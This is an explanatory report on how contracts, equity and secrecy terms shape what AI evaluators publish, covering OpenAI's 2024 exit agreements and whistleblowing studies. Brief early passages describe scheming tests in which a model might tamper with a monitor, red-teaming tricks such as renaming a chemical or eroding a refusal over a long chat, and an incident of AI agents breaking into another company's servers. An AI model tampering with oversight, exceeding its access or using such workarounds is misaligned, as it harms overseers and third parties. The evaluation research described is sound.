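# How employment and contract terms affect what AI evaluators report

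## How a test result becomes a public report, and who can stop it

AI evaluation is the testing of AI models to find out what they can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards work. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, test major models before releasing them. They publish some of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the release. Some also publish a risk report, a written argument about how much danger their models pose and why. Salaried staff do much of the testing, and short-term contractors and third-party evaluators do some of it. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit), Apollo Research and SecureBio.

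AI evaluators work under different terms. Some own shares in the company whose model they test, some have signed away the right to publish without permission, and some take no money. The terms matter most for adverse findings, because developers have a reason to delay, soften or withhold them. An adverse finding is a test result or judgement that reflects badly on a model's safety or on its developer's safety claims.

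### What evaluators look for

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help somebody do serious harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists one example, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, among the outside evaluations of GPT-5. The test consists of questions about practical work with viruses. A high score is a warning that the model could stand in for an expert.

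A misalignment test checks whether a model has goals or habits that its developer did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) focuses on scheming, in which a model pursues such goals secretly and strategically. For example, an evaluator might give a model a routine office task, place a note from engineers announcing closer monitoring among its files, and watch whether the model tampers with the monitor.

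Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to break a model's safeguards. If a model refuses to answer a question about a dangerous chemical, a tester might write the compound's name in another notation or try to get past the refusal gradually over a long conversation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes both techniques as adversarial testing.

### One finding, from test to publication

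Suppose a developer has written in a draft system card that its new model gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons. An evaluator asks 12 volunteers with no laboratory training to fix a failed procedure for growing a harmless virus, using a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Ten succeed, compared with three of 12 others who have only a search engine. This example is invented, but companies, evaluators and researchers have described the obstacles to publishing such a finding.

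An evaluator has to find a result before anyone can report it, and the terms on scope, access and time govern that search. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A week is too short to recruit 24 volunteers, so the evaluator would fall back on an existing question set and might see nothing alarming. The evaluator would then report a false negative, meaning the test missed a dangerous capability that exists, and the public would not hear of that capability even though nobody had suppressed a result.

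According to earlier research cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers also decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Developers can choose when to invite a review, and may be more willing to do so when they expect a good result. As a partial remedy, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information.

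Next the evaluator writes up the result, and the terms that affect the wording are pay, shares and legal exposure. A written record can hurt the company in court. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that a review showing the company knew of a harm and did not respond properly may help to establish negligence. The paper also cites experiments by Balafoutas and colleagues on dishonesty in groups that share a reward, and treats a rise in an AI company's market value as a possible reward of that kind. This is an inference, since the experiments did not involve AI companies. An evaluator can soften a result slightly and still write something true, for example by changing "Ten of twelve novices succeeded" to "the model offered some assistance in a limited setting".

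The finding then goes to managers, and the contract term that matters here is job security. A manager who dislikes the virus result can order another run, move the evaluator to other work or dismiss her. OpenAI's safety framework sends test results to an internal Safety Advisory Group and lets employees ask for a summary, with limits for highly sensitive material. It also lets any employee raise concerns about violations, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults that policy because it guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation.

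In a dispute in October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the company had cited the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. METR is an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers. OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". METR had published its detailed report in late August, so this is not a case of a suppressed finding, but it shows that contact between a company's safety staff and an outside evaluator can end in a dismissal whose grounds the two sides describe differently.

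A report that gets past the managers still needs clearance for publication. Publication approval is a company's contractual right to review and refuse what an evaluator wants to publish. Editorial control is the evaluator's right to decide the wording and conclusions of its own report. A right of redaction is a compromise between the two, which lets the company remove certain kinds of information and nothing else. The developer could keep the whole virus study private if it had publication approval. If it had only a narrow right of redaction, it could remove the name of the virus and the faulty step, but not the count of ten against three.

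Which of these rights a company holds has been disputed. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 account of its testing that it reviews and approves outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. In September 2026, more than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) called for evaluators to keep full editorial control. Anthropic's chief executive had publicly endorsed something close to that, and OpenAI followed. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Stan (2026) summarizes the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose what to publish, but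 that it keeps a right to sign off reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but doesn't approve whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose when the cuts are large.

A company may also be able to withdraw from an assessment before the results are published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) studies assessments in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, and it mentions exit clauses that would let a developer do this. If the contract also lets the company keep its withdrawal secret, the company can make a "silent exit", in which the public does not learn that an assessment began.

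Finally, the evaluator may repeat the finding after leaving, or take it to a government. Secrecy promises, the possible loss of her shares, and gaps in legal protection can deter her. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any existing law. Whistleblower laws commonly protect reports of lawbreaking, so they may not protect someone who reports such a release. California has since passed a law that protects some employees who report AI risks, but it leaves out contractors. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that Jacob Coxon, a researcher and not an evaluator, gave up his equity to leave Anthropic.

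### Two promises that people confuse

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise not to reveal information that the contract defines as confidential. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, and it can cover criticism that is true or based on public information.

An NDA and a non-disparagement clause restrict different statements. Suppose a company promises on its website to run a volunteer study before every major release, but a system card on the same site includes no such study. A former evaluator who reads both writes, "The company broke its promise." Her NDA does not cover that sentence, because every fact in it is public, but a non-disparagement clause could still forbid it. If she instead tells a friend, with admiration, how well an unreleased model performs, she has probably broken her NDA even though she has disparaged nobody.

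If she adds "and nobody who worked there was surprised," it is less clear whether the NDA covers her statement, because the company could argue that those words disclose internal discussions. A cautious person might therefore drop the whole statement, including the part the NDA doesn't restrict.

### The same finding in four pairs of hands

An employee works under an employment contract and usually has the legal protections that come with it. A contractor is a person or firm that the company engages for a piece of work but does not employ, and so usually lacks those protections. Vesting is the schedule by which an employee earns shares over time. An employee whose 4,000 shares vest evenly over four years has earned 1,500 after 18 months, which are her vested equity. If she leaves then, she ordinarily forfeits the other 2,500.

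| Who holds the virus finding | What they stand to lose | Who must approve their words |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried evaluator, 18 months in | Salary and 2,500 unvested shares | Company managers and lawyers |
| Contractor hired for six weeks | The next contract | The company, if the contract requires it |
| Member of a paid outside organisation | Future fees and early access to models | Their own organisation, and the company if it holds publication approval |
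| Member of an unpaid outside organisation | Early access to models and any free computing credits | The same as for the paid organisation |

The salaried evaluator sees the most of the reporting process. She can compare her result with the draft system card and object before it is published, but the company writes the card and can leave her objection out. The contractor hands over a set of scores in the sixth week and may never see the draft. A clause against publishing would stop him from reporting that the draft contradicts his result, but even without the clause, he may not know that it does.

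Someone at a paid outside organisation can put the finding in a report under the organisation's own name, if the contract allows. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and states that payment never depends on the results. That policy rules out the most direct financial pressure, but it doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will hire the same organisation next year.

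An evaluator that refuses a developer's fee doesn't have to worry about losing it, but still needs access to the developer's next model before its public release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an implicit pressure on outside assessors to avoid findings that could jeopardise such access. Free access and credits are in-kind support, and a company can withdraw them as easily as a fee. Evaluators also have a reason to report bad news, because one that never does will eventually lose the trust that makes its favourable reports valuable.

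### What a company may fairly keep secret

Some of what evaluators learn, most obviously trade secrets, ought to stay private. Data useful to evaluators, such as the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, can let a skilled outsider work out parts of the model's design. People who evaluate several companies' models may unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. Reuters' sources said companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals.

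Security is a separate ground for withholding material, because a report that explains exactly how a tester got past a safeguard also shows attackers how to do it, at least until the developer fixes the weakness. A third ground is hazardous detail. The full transcripts of the virus study, for example, would show which step had failed and how the model corrected it, and evaluators themselves have good reason to withhold that information. Other professions accept similar limits. Financial auditors owe their clients confidentiality, and American government auditors publish reports with sensitive passages removed.

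The facts a company wants to keep secret are often the same facts that show risk. For example, details of how a monitoring system works are valuable property, but readers need them to judge whether the system can fail. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Charnock and colleagues, in the paper on embedded assessments, suggest a workable rule. The company gets a narrowly defined right to redact, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. A company with honest reasons for secrecy gives up little under this rule, so insisting on a broader right is harder to justify.

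### Why suppression is hard to measure

Suppressed findings usually leave no public trace. If ten of 20 assessments are adverse and six of those ten are never published, the public sees 14 reports, four of them adverse. The apparent adverse rate is 29%, while the true rate is 50%. The public record would look the same if only 14 assessments had been done, four of them adverse, and all had been published. Counting published reports therefore can't show how much employment and contract terms affect what evaluators report, and softened wording makes the count even less reliable.

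The remaining evidence is indirect. Contracts show what a company could block, but a right that a company never uses does no direct harm. Insiders can describe how a company used its rights, but they have a stake in the story, and the OpenAI dismissals show how far two accounts can differ. When two reviewers examine the same model or document under different terms, a difference between their conclusions is some evidence of the terms' effect, although one reviewer may simply have had more time or skill. Experiments give the best evidence of cause and effect, because a researcher can change who pays the reviewer and keep everything else the same. The existing experiments come from other fields, such as pollution control, and how far their results apply to AI is a matter of judgement. *Key Institutional Considerations* still lists when, why and how independent evaluators can be swayed as a question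 that needs research.

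## OpenAI's exit agreements and the vested equity of departing staff

On 17 May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Piper wrote that employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Employees ordinarily regard vested equity as pay they have already received. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual".

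Some people who leave OpenAI go on to evaluate its models for other organisations. In 2024, former OpenAI staff held senior posts at METR, Apollo Research and the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. A promise not to criticise OpenAI could still apply in such a job and affect what the person was willing to write.

### How the documents fitted together

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which gave them a share of the company's future profits. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the rules for these units. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, signed it on 10 April 2023. A quarter of each grant vested after a year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. A departing employee had to sign a general release of claims within 60 days to keep her vested units.

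A general release is usually a promise not to sue over past events, so a new employee who read this rule had little reason to expect a ban on criticism. But the rule let OpenAI decide what the release would contain, and she would not see the text until she resigned. She then received a separation letter and a contract headed "General Release", which contained the lifelong promises (OpenAI, 2024).

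| Document | Term | Consequence for a leaver with vested units |
|---|---|---|
| Equity rules, 2023 | She must sign a release within 60 days | If she doesn't, her units fall to zero |
| Equity rules, 2023 | OpenAI may remove a member whose membership it judges, in good faith, to be materially harmful | It can then cancel her units |
| Equity rules, 2023 | OpenAI may buy out a former employee at fair market value whenever it likes | She misses any later rise in price |
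| Equity rules, 2023 | OpenAI decides who may take part in a share sale | She may hold units that she can't turn into money |
| General Release, 2024 | She must not disparage OpenAI, with no end date | Criticism based on public facts may count as a breach |
| General Release, 2024 | She must keep the terms secret from everyone but close family and professional advisers | Colleagues can't learn why she is silent |
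| General Release, 2024 | After a proven breach, OpenAI can recover the units, damages and legal fees | Signing doesn't end the risk |
| General Release, 2024 | The contract is void unless she signs within seven days | She has little time to consult a lawyer |

OpenAI pressed staff to meet the shorter of the two deadlines. Vox reported that when one departing employee asked for another week to get legal advice, a company representative replied that the contract required a signature within seven days. Another who asked for more time was told that not signing could affect their equity.

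Vox also described a man who declined the first contract and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then sent papers that dropped the threat to cancel his units and instead threatened to exclude him from future share sales. At a private company, the two threats have nearly the same effect. No stock exchange listed OpenAI's units, and holders needed the company's consent to transfer them. The practical way to sell was a tender offer, in which the company lets investors buy from employees. A CNBC story republished by Newsio (2024) counted three such rounds between mid-2021 and March 2024. Someone excluded from every round would have had no practical way to sell, though OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had taken nothing away.

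The contract covered only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and it let the signer give information to any state or federal agency. An evaluator might reasonably have concluded that the contract didn't cover a sober test report. But it had no exception for true statements, and a report that rates OpenAI's model as more dangerous than a rival's harms the company's reputation.

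### Two million dollars and a small chance of losing it

Suppose an evaluator leaves OpenAI with vested units worth $2 million and $200,000 in other savings, and signs the release. A year later she reads an OpenAI system card and concludes that the published results don't support its claim about biological risk. She could write an article about this using only public facts, but OpenAI could treat the article as disparagement and try to recover the units.

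Let *p* be the chance, as she sees it, that OpenAI would try and succeed. Her average loss from publishing is *p* × $2 million. Suppose she would pay up to $50,000 to have the article out. She then publishes only if *p* is below 50,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 2.5%.

In practice a smaller chance would be enough, because the units are most of what she owns. Economists often assume that people care about proportional changes in wealth, so falling from $2 million to $1 million hurts as much as falling from $200,000 to $100,000. On that assumption, the most she would pay to remove the risk is $2.2 million × (1 − (0.2 ÷ 2.2)^*p*).

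| Chance of losing the units | Average loss | What she would pay to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $52,000 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $249,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $469,000 |

Even at 1%, the risk outweighs the $50,000. These invented figures leave out damages and legal fees, which would make her even more cautious. The public might gain far more than $50,000 from the article, but she alone would bear the risk of writing it.

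A company may never have to carry out a threat to cancel vested equity, because if every departing employee signs and keeps quiet, there is no breach to punish. The record would show no cancellations whether the clause had silenced everyone or nobody had taken it seriously.

At least one signer, Beth Barnes, could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. Barnes, who left OpenAI and later led research at METR, wrote in a comment on the 2024 LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take her equity. She had also assumed that the non-disparagement clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. She sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work.

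Barnes nevertheless thought signing had probably affected her somewhat. She wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. Outside evaluators need that trust to get access, so they have a reason to honour even a clause that a court would be unlikely to enforce.

### The apology and the release of former staff

The day after Piper's first story, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never used the provision and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). Vox then published the 2023 equity rules with his signature on them. A chief executive can sign a long document without reading every clause, so the signature doesn't prove that he knew about the provision. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its rival Anthropic, alleged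 in a court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. The declaration accompanied a brief by twelve former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). The judge declined to accept the brief.

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released former staff from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual clause, the company and the employee each promise not to criticise the other. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress the company had caused.

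In a statement quoted by Quartz, OpenAI added that it had never taken equity even from people who didn't sign. This is more informative than saying only that it had never cancelled anyone's equity, because the company could have carried out its threat each time someone refused. But the statement came too late for anyone who had already signed out of fear.

Outsiders could not easily tell how many people OpenAI had released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but counted only five who had publicly reported their release. One former employee offered a possible reason for the low number. OpenAI's email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret, so the employee asked OpenAI for permission before mentioning it to anyone. Another former employee quoted a different wording, in which OpenAI said it did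 "not intend to enforce" the agreement. Barnes noted that her release was an informal email, although the contract allowed changes only in a document that both sides had signed.

Piper joined the discussion and was confident that OpenAI had released almost everyone. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the reversal told her afterwards that they had been released, and many others confirmed it. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get an email, but in the cases she knew of they could get a release by asking. The exceptions were people with mutual agreements, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and probably those who had left to found Anthropic. Piper's evidence is stronger than the count of public statements because she had asked people directly, though it covers only those willing to talk to a reporter.

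The May message left OpenAI's other powers over the units in place. The company gave up some of them a month later, according to Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), another republished CNBC story. It promised not to force anyone to sell units back at fair market value, and it began allowing former staff who worked for competitors to take part in share sales. It also set the same sales limit for current and former employees. In at least two earlier rounds, current employees could sell up to $10 million each and former employees only $2 million. Current staff still had priority when people wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy.

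### The refusal, the letter and the complaint

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He told The New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of what he owned, and that he was prepared to lose it. His position was close to that of the evaluator in the example, but he chose differently, so the prospect of losing that much money doesn't keep everyone silent.

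In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped to organise an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, six of them anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or to retaliate through an employee's vested equity
- to set up an anonymous channel to the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
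- to let staff raise concerns about risk in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The campaign produced few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one from Kokotajlo in the newspaper story that accompanied the letter. He reported that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its search engine Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at first, but later told The New York Times that it had run small tests with an early version of the model before a joint safety board reviewed them. The allegation concerned a skipped safety review rather than a suppressed test result.

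Platformer suggested that the charges seemed thin because the signatories' agreements with the companies prevented them from saying more. By then OpenAI had released most former staff from the non-disparagement clause. They were still bound by confidentiality, which is why the letter's fourth request went further than the others.

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up whistleblower payments and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

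The 2024 General Release supports the allegation about money more than the one about consent. One clause requires the signer to get written permission from the chief operating officer before disclosing proprietary information, but another leaves her free to give information to any state or federal agency. That second clause also has her waive any monetary recovery if an agency pursues a claim on her behalf. The waiver doesn't mention SEC awards by name, but a departing employee with seven days to decide could easily have thought it covered them.

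When the SEC collects more than $1 million in penalties, it pays a successful whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the amount collected. If a tip led to a $20 million penalty, the award would be between $2 million and $6 million, enough to replace the units in the example. But a departing employee who believed she had waived the award would have seen only the risk of losing her units.

### Anthropic's clauses

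Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024, after LessWrong users raised the matter, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the site that Anthropic's severance agreements had included such a clause by default, as had some of its employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied the clauses to vested equity and had been removing them from its standard agreements since June. He added that former staff who had signed one were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who raised safety concerns.

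Someone who refuses to sign a severance agreement usually gives up an extra payment, perhaps a few months' salary, and keeps everything she has already earned. An OpenAI employee who refused to sign on leaving risked losing equity she had earned years earlier. The two cases were more alike in their secrecy, since McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention the clause at all.

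Anthropic later made a more general commitment in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages risks from its models. It promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. The commitment does not release anyone from confidentiality obligations.

### Share sales and internal channels since 2024

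In a later share sale, in December 2024, about 400 current and former OpenAI employees could sell units to the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*. Current employees were guaranteed the chance to sell up to $10 million each, but former employees only $2 million. An evaluator with $6 million in units could therefore have counted on selling all of them if he stayed but only a third if he left, while one with $2 million would have lost nothing by leaving.

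The next sale, in October 2025, was open to current and former employees who had held their shares for more than two years. Newsio (2025) reported that they sold $6.6 billion of the $10.3 billion in shares that OpenAI had authorised, so the priority for current staff probably made little difference. 李 reported in *IPO前再套现* (in Chinese) that a further sale of about $7 billion in August 2026 also included former staff and valued OpenAI at $852 billion. OpenAI's valuation had been a little over $80 billion when Vox published its story. The value of each unit rose by a smaller proportion because the company issued new shares, but a threat to vested equity would still frighten people more now than it did then.

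Anthropic opened its own share sale to current and former employees in February 2026 (Gülen, 2026, *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*). It then filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*), and OpenAI filed in the same month. Once a company lists its shares, former employees can sell through a broker, usually after a waiting period, and the company can no longer choose who sells. Employees who resign or lose their jobs after a listing still forfeit their unvested shares. Accounting researchers have studied whether the prospect of losing unvested shares keeps people quiet at ordinary companies.

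In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that of the seven AI companies it graded, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Since January 2026 California has required the largest AI developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns.

### The missing suppressed result

Nobody has publicly traced an unpublished test result to any of these clauses, which is a serious objection to treating them as a cause of suppression. Part of the answer is that an unpublished result is confidential, so an NDA already prevents a former employee from revealing it, and a non-disparagement clause adds little. Barnes made the same point in her comment, where she put confidentiality first among the main forces that hold back criticism of AI companies. She also listed researchers' wish to remain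 neutral experts and the companies' informal powers, such as becoming less willing to do joint research or making life harder for a critic's former colleagues. OpenAI's reversal in 2024 did not change any of these forces.

The clause also does little to explain silence inside OpenAI. The secrecy requirement kept many current employees from learning about the clause before May 2024, so the clause could not have led them to soften test reports before then. For most staff, any effect would have begun when they resigned, and it would mainly have discouraged opinions about public material, such as whether a system card claims too much.

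Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about how strong that effect was. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been under the clause and still had a financial interest in the company, thought OpenAI's wide use of such agreements was highly inappropriate. But he doubted that people in evaluation and policy jobs felt particularly constrained in their official work, which seldom requires them to disparage a company. He acknowledged that the effect depended on how individuals felt, which outsiders could hardly observe.

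Another participant worried about the lead author of an evaluation that was much harsher on OpenAI than on its competitors. She might fear losing her equity whether or not her report legally counted as disparagement. She could tell readers that she owned OpenAI units, but not what she had promised to keep them. Readers would then have no way to discount a mild verdict from her, which is a problem even if she never changed her report.

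A third commenter, who thought it unfair to accuse individuals without proof, said three things together would count as evidence: someone in a position of trust made a bland statement about OpenAI, it later emerged that this person probably knew of something bad, and the non-disparagement clause explained the omission better than ordinary confidentiality did. The last condition would be hard to meet even if the clause had worked as its critics feared, because former employees who knew something bad from the inside had usually promised both confidentiality and non-disparagement.

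## Two studies of stock options and secrecy agreements in ordinary companies

Nobody can count suppressed AI test results, so this section uses evidence from ordinary companies. Economists have used exposed accounting frauds and millions of employer reviews to estimate how stock options and secrecy agreements affect what employees reveal.

### Stock options at companies with false accounts

A stock option is a right to buy a share later at today's price. If the price is $20 today and $50 when an employee uses her option, she makes $30. If the price drops below $20, the option is worth nothing to her unless the price recovers. Everyone who holds options therefore gains when false accounts push up the share price, and can lose that gain if someone reveals that the accounts are false.

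*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether companies with false accounts used stock options to keep ordinary staff quiet. According to Posner's (2016) summary, the study covered 784 shareholder lawsuits at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, and compared these companies with a control group that had followed the reporting rules.

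| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all the company's stock |
|---|---|
| Misreporting companies, before the violation | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, during the violation | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after exposure | 1.67% |
| Control companies | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies with an employee whistleblower, during the violation | 1.37% |
| Misreporting companies without one, during the violation | 2.44% |

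The last two figures must come from a slightly different set of companies than the 2.49%, which is higher than both.

During the violation, the misreporting companies' option grants were 0.87 percentage points higher than the control group's, but only 0.32 points higher than their own grants before it. If the control companies' grants were stable, most of the gap existed before any misreporting began, so the misreporting companies can't have created that part to buy silence about it. A growing company that wants to keep its staff, or one that is short of cash, also has reason to pay in options.

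The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to whether employees stay silent. Companies that avoided whistleblowing had granted 78% more options than companies where someone blew the whistle. Their staff also held more options in total, covering 6.14% of the stock compared with 3.47%. Company size could explain some of this difference, and the averages can't rule that out. A mature manufacturer with 50,000 employees may grant options on a smaller share of its stock than a software firm with 500, and it has a hundred times as many people who might report a fraud.

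Call and colleagues described their evidence as "circumstantial" because they couldn't observe why employees spoke or kept quiet. Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the paper, agreed and found the evidence puzzling in several respects. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) tested two of the rival explanations on a related question in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*. When companies gave ordinary staff more options, they also did more to manage their reported profits, mainly through business decisions rather than bookkeeping estimates. Neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained the link. That makes it more likely that options affect staff behaviour, but the staff may have been trying to meet profit targets rather than hiding anything.

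The study of misreporting companies also had no data on vesting dates, so it can't show whether people kept quiet because they expected to forfeit unvested options or because they feared the share price would fall. Nothing in the study resembles OpenAI's exit agreements, which threatened equity that staff had already earned.

### Who exposes fraud, and at what cost

Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the Journal of Finance in 2010). They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought the alleged fraud to light. In 152 cases, it was a person or body outside the company's management. Employees accounted for 17% of these cases, more than any other group, while auditors accounted for about 10% and the SEC for 7%.

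In 82% of the cases where a named employee exposed a fraud, which works out at 14 of 17, the employee reported losing the job, resigning under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. Many moved to another industry and sometimes to another town. The paper gives two figures for the share of employee whistleblowers who concealed their identity, 45% in its introduction and 37% in its detailed analysis. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 14% to 15% of auditors whose client committed a fraud that someone else exposed. The auditors who exposed a fraud didn't win noticeably more new business afterwards.

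The study probably understates what employees in general would lose by speaking up, because it includes only people who did, and they presumably had the most to gain or the least to lose. It also can't show how many others knew about a fraud and stayed silent.

Under American law, someone who reveals that a company has defrauded the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, so Dyck and colleagues estimated the effect of rewards by comparing healthcare with other industries. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of the frauds elsewhere. Three employees in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

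Healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards, so the economists checked several other explanations. Regulated industries in general didn't have more employee whistleblowers. Companies with fewer layers of management did, but the healthcare effect remained after accounting for this. Weak lawsuits were also less common in healthcare, which counts against the idea that rewards mainly attract false accusations. But the percentages imply only about nine employee cases among 22 healthcare frauds, so a few different cases would change the result considerably.

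Experiments support the basic finding, with some qualifications. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found in a laboratory experiment that rewards made people more likely to report and did little to weaken their other motives. NC State (2015) described an experiment that suggested an offer of money can make people treat reporting as a financial decision, so an offer that seems too small may discourage them. Legal protection did less than rewards in the fraud study, where Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, affected employee whistleblowing.

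### Employer reviews after three states narrowed NDAs

In 2019, California and New Jersey stopped employers from using NDAs to hide certain kinds of unlawful conduct at work, and Illinois did the same in 2020. California's law was the broadest. It named non-disparagement clauses, covered all unlawful acts in the workplace and applied to agreements that people had already signed. All three laws left trade secret protection in place.

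Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, looked for the effect in more than 3.6 million reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers from one to five stars. They couldn't see which reviewers had signed an NDA, so they used a survey of 33,000 workers to estimate how common NDAs were in each of 15 industries. The estimates ranged from 41% of workers in construction to 70% in professional and technical services.

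Their method combines three comparisons, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose the average rating of California's technical firms falls by 0.20 stars after the law, while the rating of its construction firms falls by 0.05, a difference of 0.15 stars. Comparing industries within California removes anything that affected all its employers equally, such as new rules on harassment training. Now suppose that in Texas, which passed no such law, technical firms lose 0.05 stars over the same months and construction firms lose nothing. Subtracting that 0.05-star difference removes the nationwide trend in each industry and leaves 0.10 stars as the estimated effect of the law.

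In the real data, ratings fell by about 0.16 stars, or 5%, in an industry with typical NDA use. One-star reviews became 16% more common and five-star reviews about 14% less common. Reviewers also became more willing to give their job title when they left a poor rating. The final version of the study appeared in a scientific journal in 2026. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), that version found that ratings fell by about 6%, mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and the section on an employer's drawbacks grew about 8% longer, while the section on its good points stayed the same length.

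A change in who writes reviews could produce such a result. First-time reviewers wrote about nine in ten of the reviews, and the share of women among reviewers rose by 5% after the laws. People who stayed silent under an NDA and wrote once the law changed are part of the effect that the study set out to measure. But the laws also came after the #MeToo movement, which might have encouraged new people to write even without them. When Sockin and colleagues followed individuals who had reviewed more than one employer, ratings still fell, by 11%. Allowing for news coverage of NDAs reduced the main estimate by a fifth.

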